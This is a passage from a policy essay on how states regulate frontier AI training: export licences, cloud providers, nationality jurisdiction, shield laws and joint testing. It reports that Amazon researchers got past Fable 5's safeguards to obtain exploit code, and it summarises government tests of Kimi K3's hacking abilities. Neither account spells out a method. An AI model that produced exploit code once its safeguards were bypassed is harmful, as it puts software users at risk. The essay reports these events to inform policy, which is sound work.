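The condition would also be unfair if it applied only to exported chips. An American developer that trains in Texas exports nothing and needs no licence, so developers could avoid the condition by training in the United States, and Brazil or the United Arab Emirates could reasonably call it protectionism. For the condition to be credible, the United States would have to impose the same tests at home.

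### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

A developer that rents its chips depends on a cloud company throughout a training run. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when a foreigner used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have covered the expected size and dates of the run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have had to identify their customers. The department apparently never finished the rule.

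In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues argued more broadly that cloud companies could keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. A cloud company can usually tell training from ordinary use, and estimate how much computing a customer has used, without reading the customer's data. Regulators could compare these records with the FLOP figures that developers report, which nobody currently checks.

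The November rule revives part of the idea by requiring data centres to investigate who owns their customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that the United States needed such checks to enforce its existing rules. But the new rule does not require data centres to ask what their customers are training or how.

A cloud company could do more to enforce a safety rule than a chip seller could. Before assigning chips to a developer, it could ask for proof that the developer had arranged independent tests, and it could stop the training run if the developer cancelled the tests. It would not know whether the tests were any good, so it would need a certificate from someone it trusted.

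C could itself try to impose this duty on a cloud company that has customers and property in C, by forbidding it to rent chips for untested frontier runs anywhere and fining its local branch if it did. For a country without a chip industry, this is the most promising way to use control of computing, because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and sell to customers almost everywhere. But C would be regulating a contract between two foreign companies for a data centre in B, and the cloud company might leave C rather than lose a frontier developer as a customer. The rule also would not affect a developer that owns its data centre.

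### Who holds the lever

Only a few countries make something that advanced chips cannot do without:

| Country | What it supplies | Main limit on its use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, design software, chipmaking machines | American developers at home need no export licence |
| Taiwan | Most advanced chip production | Relies on American machines and military support |
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | Machines already delivered keep working |
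| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | An American company, Micron, makes it too |
| Japan | Specialised chemicals and machines | Acts on chip factories, several steps before a training run |
| China | Refined rare earths, and its own AI chips | Cannot yet make enough chips for export |

The Dutch government has stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, after American pressure. In October 2025 China issued its own version of the foreign direct product rule, which covered some foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the rule for a year the following month, during a trade truce with the United States. More countries may adopt similar rules, and exporting a chip could then require permission from several governments with different aims.

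The EU has more power over chips than its AI Act suggests, because the Dutch company ASML has no real competitor in making the machines that produce advanced chips. But the Dutch government issues the export licences for those machines. If it used the licences to demand safety tests in distant data centres, the demand would have to pass from TSMC, which buys the machines, to the chip designers and then to the data centre's owner. Each would have a reason to look for another supplier, and the American government could object at any point.

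Kenya has no comparable product to withhold. Brazil has large deposits of rare earths but no significant refining industry. Its own buyers now need an American licence. The realistic course for both countries is to ask the United States to put safety tests into its licences.

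## What can the developer's home government do to help or obstruct?

Congress could require safety tests from an American developer that trains in Abu Dhabi without relying on export licences. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its nationals' conduct abroad, so moving the data centre to another country does not free a developer from its home government's rules.

### Following the company abroad

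Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in France, tested this principle in the 1920s. An American consul in Paris served him with subpoenas to testify in a trial over the Teapot Dome bribery scandal, but he refused to come home. A court fined him $60,000, to be paid from his property in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the fines in 1932 because Blackmer, as a citizen, still had to obey American law while abroad. Other countries also widely accept and use citizenship as a basis for jurisdiction, according to the American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a guide for judges.

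A cannot send inspectors into B without B's consent, but it rarely needs to, because its officials can search the developer's head office, question its managers and order the company to bring its test records to A.

A company's nationality is less obvious than a person's. The United States sometimes goes by where a company is incorporated, its main place of business, or both. A developer could set up a subsidiary in B to do the training, and the subsidiary would count as B's company. A could then hold the parent responsible for what the subsidiary does. The American embargo on Cuba goes further by binding foreign companies that Americans own or control, which has annoyed allied governments for decades.

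American officials have already used nationality as a basis for regulating AI training abroad. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that a "U.S. person" may need a licence for any work that could help train a model for a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. An American engineer at a data centre in Malaysia could need such a licence. The warning covers only people who know that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but a law on safety tests could also bind U.S. persons working abroad.

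Moving the whole company may not be enough either. Manus, a developer of AI agents founded in Wuhan and Beijing, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Meta bought it that December for $2 billion. In April 2026 China issued a one-sentence order, without reasons, for the two companies to undo the deal, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that Manus was independent again under its founders by September.

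China used its law on foreign investment, so the case is not a pure example of nationality jurisdiction. It also had power over the two co-founders, who had been barred from leaving China since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. A developer whose founders never returned to their home country would be harder to control.

### The order of 12 June 2026

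The United States showed a home state's power most clearly when it acted against Anthropic. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop*. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

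The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that one narrow flaw had led the government to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

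The two sides still disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but nearly 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the order. The government published no evidence. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a further explanation for the order, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, rests on a single source.

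On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, together with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company had changed by then:

- It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.
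- It promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them.
- It promised to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

The classifier runs outside the model, and Anthropic reported no retraining. The promises come closer to what C wants because they would bring in outside testers before release, but they don't cover testing during training. They are also voluntary. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted similar limits without an order when it restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

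### Is using a model remotely an export?

The United States had ample authority over an American company under international law, but it is much less clear that American law authorized what the Commerce Department did.

Export rules cover both sending controlled technology abroad and "releasing" it to a foreigner at home. People who use the AI model Fable receive its answers but never its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model. The essay compares a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rule on releases to foreigners in the United States excludes object code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

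The government's own record also weakens the case that BIS can control remote access. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and they were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House of Representatives would have had little need to pass the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had this power. The bill was still before Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

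The Commerce Department could argue that access to a model amounts to release, because a rival with enough of its answers could copy its abilities through distillation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests another argument based on the rules' definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Some of Fable's answers might contain such information about tools for cyberattacks. That could justify controlling those answers, but the letter covered every use of the model. The letter also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to Canadians and Germans.

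No judge has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic had complied on the first evening despite its objections.

### Hours instead of months

The United States got both models taken offline within hours and a new safeguard put in place within 18 days. No market state has made a developer act that quickly. Italy needed about four weeks in 2023 to get privacy changes from OpenAI, Brazil kept X offline for more than five weeks, and the EU waited about five months to test a Mythos model. Their orders applied only in their own territory, while the American order also removed Fable from C.

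Part of that reach was accidental. The order let American citizens use the models, and Anthropic shut them out only because it could not tell which users were citizens. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the government probably did not intend to cut Europe off and used export control because no other legal tool was ready.

Acting quickly also had drawbacks. The government had published no standard for when a model is too dangerous, so other developers could not know how to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which made it harder to tell whether the action was a safety measure or a punishment. A law with clear criteria and a right of appeal would have taken longer but been fairer.

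The United States could also use its authority over American companies to regulate training. It could require outside tests halfway through every American frontier run, wherever the run takes place, and check the records in San Francisco. It has chosen not to require these tests, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up only voluntary government testing before release.

C therefore benefits from A's power only when A wants the same thing, and A can also obstruct C. While the June order was in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence to show either model to C's testers, even if C's law required that access.

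### Tariffs and visa bans

The US government has also pressured countries that regulate American technology companies. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and rules. That August he also threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries that kept such rules.

The results have varied a good deal:

| Target | American pressure | What happened next |
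|---|---|---|
| Canada, June 2025 | Trump broke off trade talks over a tax on digital services | Canada dropped the tax two days later |
| EU, September 2025 | Threat of tariffs while a fine on Google was pending | The fine reportedly slipped by a few days, then came to €2.95 billion |
| Brazil, July 2025 | 50% tariff on many goods, sanctions on Justice Moraes | Brazil passed a new online child safety law in September |
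| EU, December 2025 | Visa bans on five Europeans | The EU opened its investigation of Grok a month later |

The five Europeans included Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The others led groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The State Department accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. It announced the bans less than three weeks after the EU fined X €120 million under the Act. A visa ban has little effect on a serving official in Brussels, but it may matter more to a researcher who works with American laboratories.

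Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, which helps explain why it gave way so quickly. But its dispute was over a tax, and a government may give up revenue more readily than a safety rule. Brazil, which refused to yield, depends less on American buyers. The US tariff on Brazil was also a response to the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, so Brazil's refusal was not only about platforms.

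The EU has kept issuing fines, including one on Google in July 2026 that prompted another tariff threat. But the number of fines doesn't show how many cases officials dropped or scaled back. The EU also postponed parts of the AI Act in 2026, but both the American government and many European companies had wanted lighter rules, and it would be hard to separate their influence.

Britain's dispute with Apple suggests how a developer's home government could obstruct foreign rules on AI training. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted backups readable to British investigators, reportedly including those of users abroad. American officials objected that this would expose Americans' data. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Britain then reportedly issued a new order covering only British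 users.

The home state's objection therefore narrowed the order but did not end it. C could not make the same concession about a training run, because the same run serves every other market too.

### Laws against obeying foreign orders

A home state can also pass a shield law, which protects its companies from foreign orders or forbids them to comply. Many of these laws began as defences against the United States. Britain's 1980 Protection of Trading Interests Act lets ministers forbid companies to obey certain foreign measures. A 1996 EU regulation bars European companies from complying with some American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. This could stop a Chinese developer from handing its training logs to a court in C.

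These laws have a mixed record. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that American judges could order French companies to disclose documents despite a French law against disclosing them. After the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies such as Total left Iran despite the EU regulation, because they needed the American market more than they feared penalties at home. For the same reason, an American developer caught between its own government and C would usually obey its own government.

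The United States has fewer general shield laws but has been moving toward more. The SPEECH Act of 2010 stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free-speech protections. Legislators in Wyoming have proposed letting people sue foreign governments over censorship orders, an idea promoted by 4chan's lawyer. Suits under such a law would face the same immunity that defeated 4chan's own suit, because that immunity comes from federal law and a state cannot remove it.

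The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relied instead on existing American consumer law, which it enforces. In August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned more than a dozen technology companies that they might break that law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy a foreign government. The FTC could hardly use the same reasoning against a safety test that doesn't affect privacy or speech. It would have a stronger case if C required developers to hand over users' conversations or make a model refuse lawful questions.

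### The American objection

One objection to foreign rules is that fines based on worldwide revenue fall mostly on American companies, because most of the largest platforms and AI developers are American. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that heavy regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its companies.

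Speech is also at issue. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued in a 2025 report that platforms tend to apply one set of content rules worldwide, so European law, which Americans have no vote on, ends up limiting what Americans may say to one another.

The objection about votes is as fair here as it is for Texans affected by California's rules. But the United States also imposes rules on people who can't vote in its elections. Its chip rules bind companies in Taiwan and Brazil, and its June order took a product away from people in every country. The speech argument is also weaker against a test of whether a model can help build a weapon than against an order to delete posts. The objection about cost still stands, though C could reduce the cost by accepting A's tests.

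### Testing together

Governments have had some success in testing models jointly. On 16 July 2026 China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said the weights would follow by 27 July. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of its hacking abilities, which Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, summarise:

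| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Took full control in 41 browser-engine tasks | 0 | About 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed the whole attack | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary users would not get those results. They found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

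The British and American test results were useful to a country such as Kenya, which could read them for free before the model's weights were due for release and warn its banks and hospitals. Neither Britain nor the United States is the home state of Moonshot, the developer, so governments can test a model without the home government's help once it is on sale. But the two governments were testing a finished model and had no power to delay the release of its weights.

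Kenya has also taken part directly, as a member of an international network of government AI testing bodies that began work in November 2024. In one joint exercise, members tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. American and European developers might well have missed this, so a country without a frontier industry can contribute something A's testers lack. The exercise used models that were already public.

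Cooperation before release has gone mostly to countries with something to offer. Britain's institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch because it has skilled staff and a long relationship with Anthropic. Britain learned about the model early, but British users lost access on 12 June along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the order made no exception for allies at first, and they recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access in advance.

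Governments can also remove legal obstacles for one another. American law normally stops companies from giving the contents of messages to foreign police, who used to wait months for help through diplomatic channels. Since October 2022, an agreement has let British authorities send orders in serious criminal cases directly to American companies. They made more than 20,000 requests in the first two years. A similar agreement on AI could let A's developers give approved testers from C test results or supervised access to a half-trained model.

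Mutual recognition would require less of both sides. C would accept A's tests as it might accept another country's drug inspections, and A would share the results. No such agreement for frontier training is publicly known, and A would first need tests that C could rely on. American testing is voluntary, takes place shortly before release and is often confidential, so C would have to trust a certificate without knowing what A had checked.
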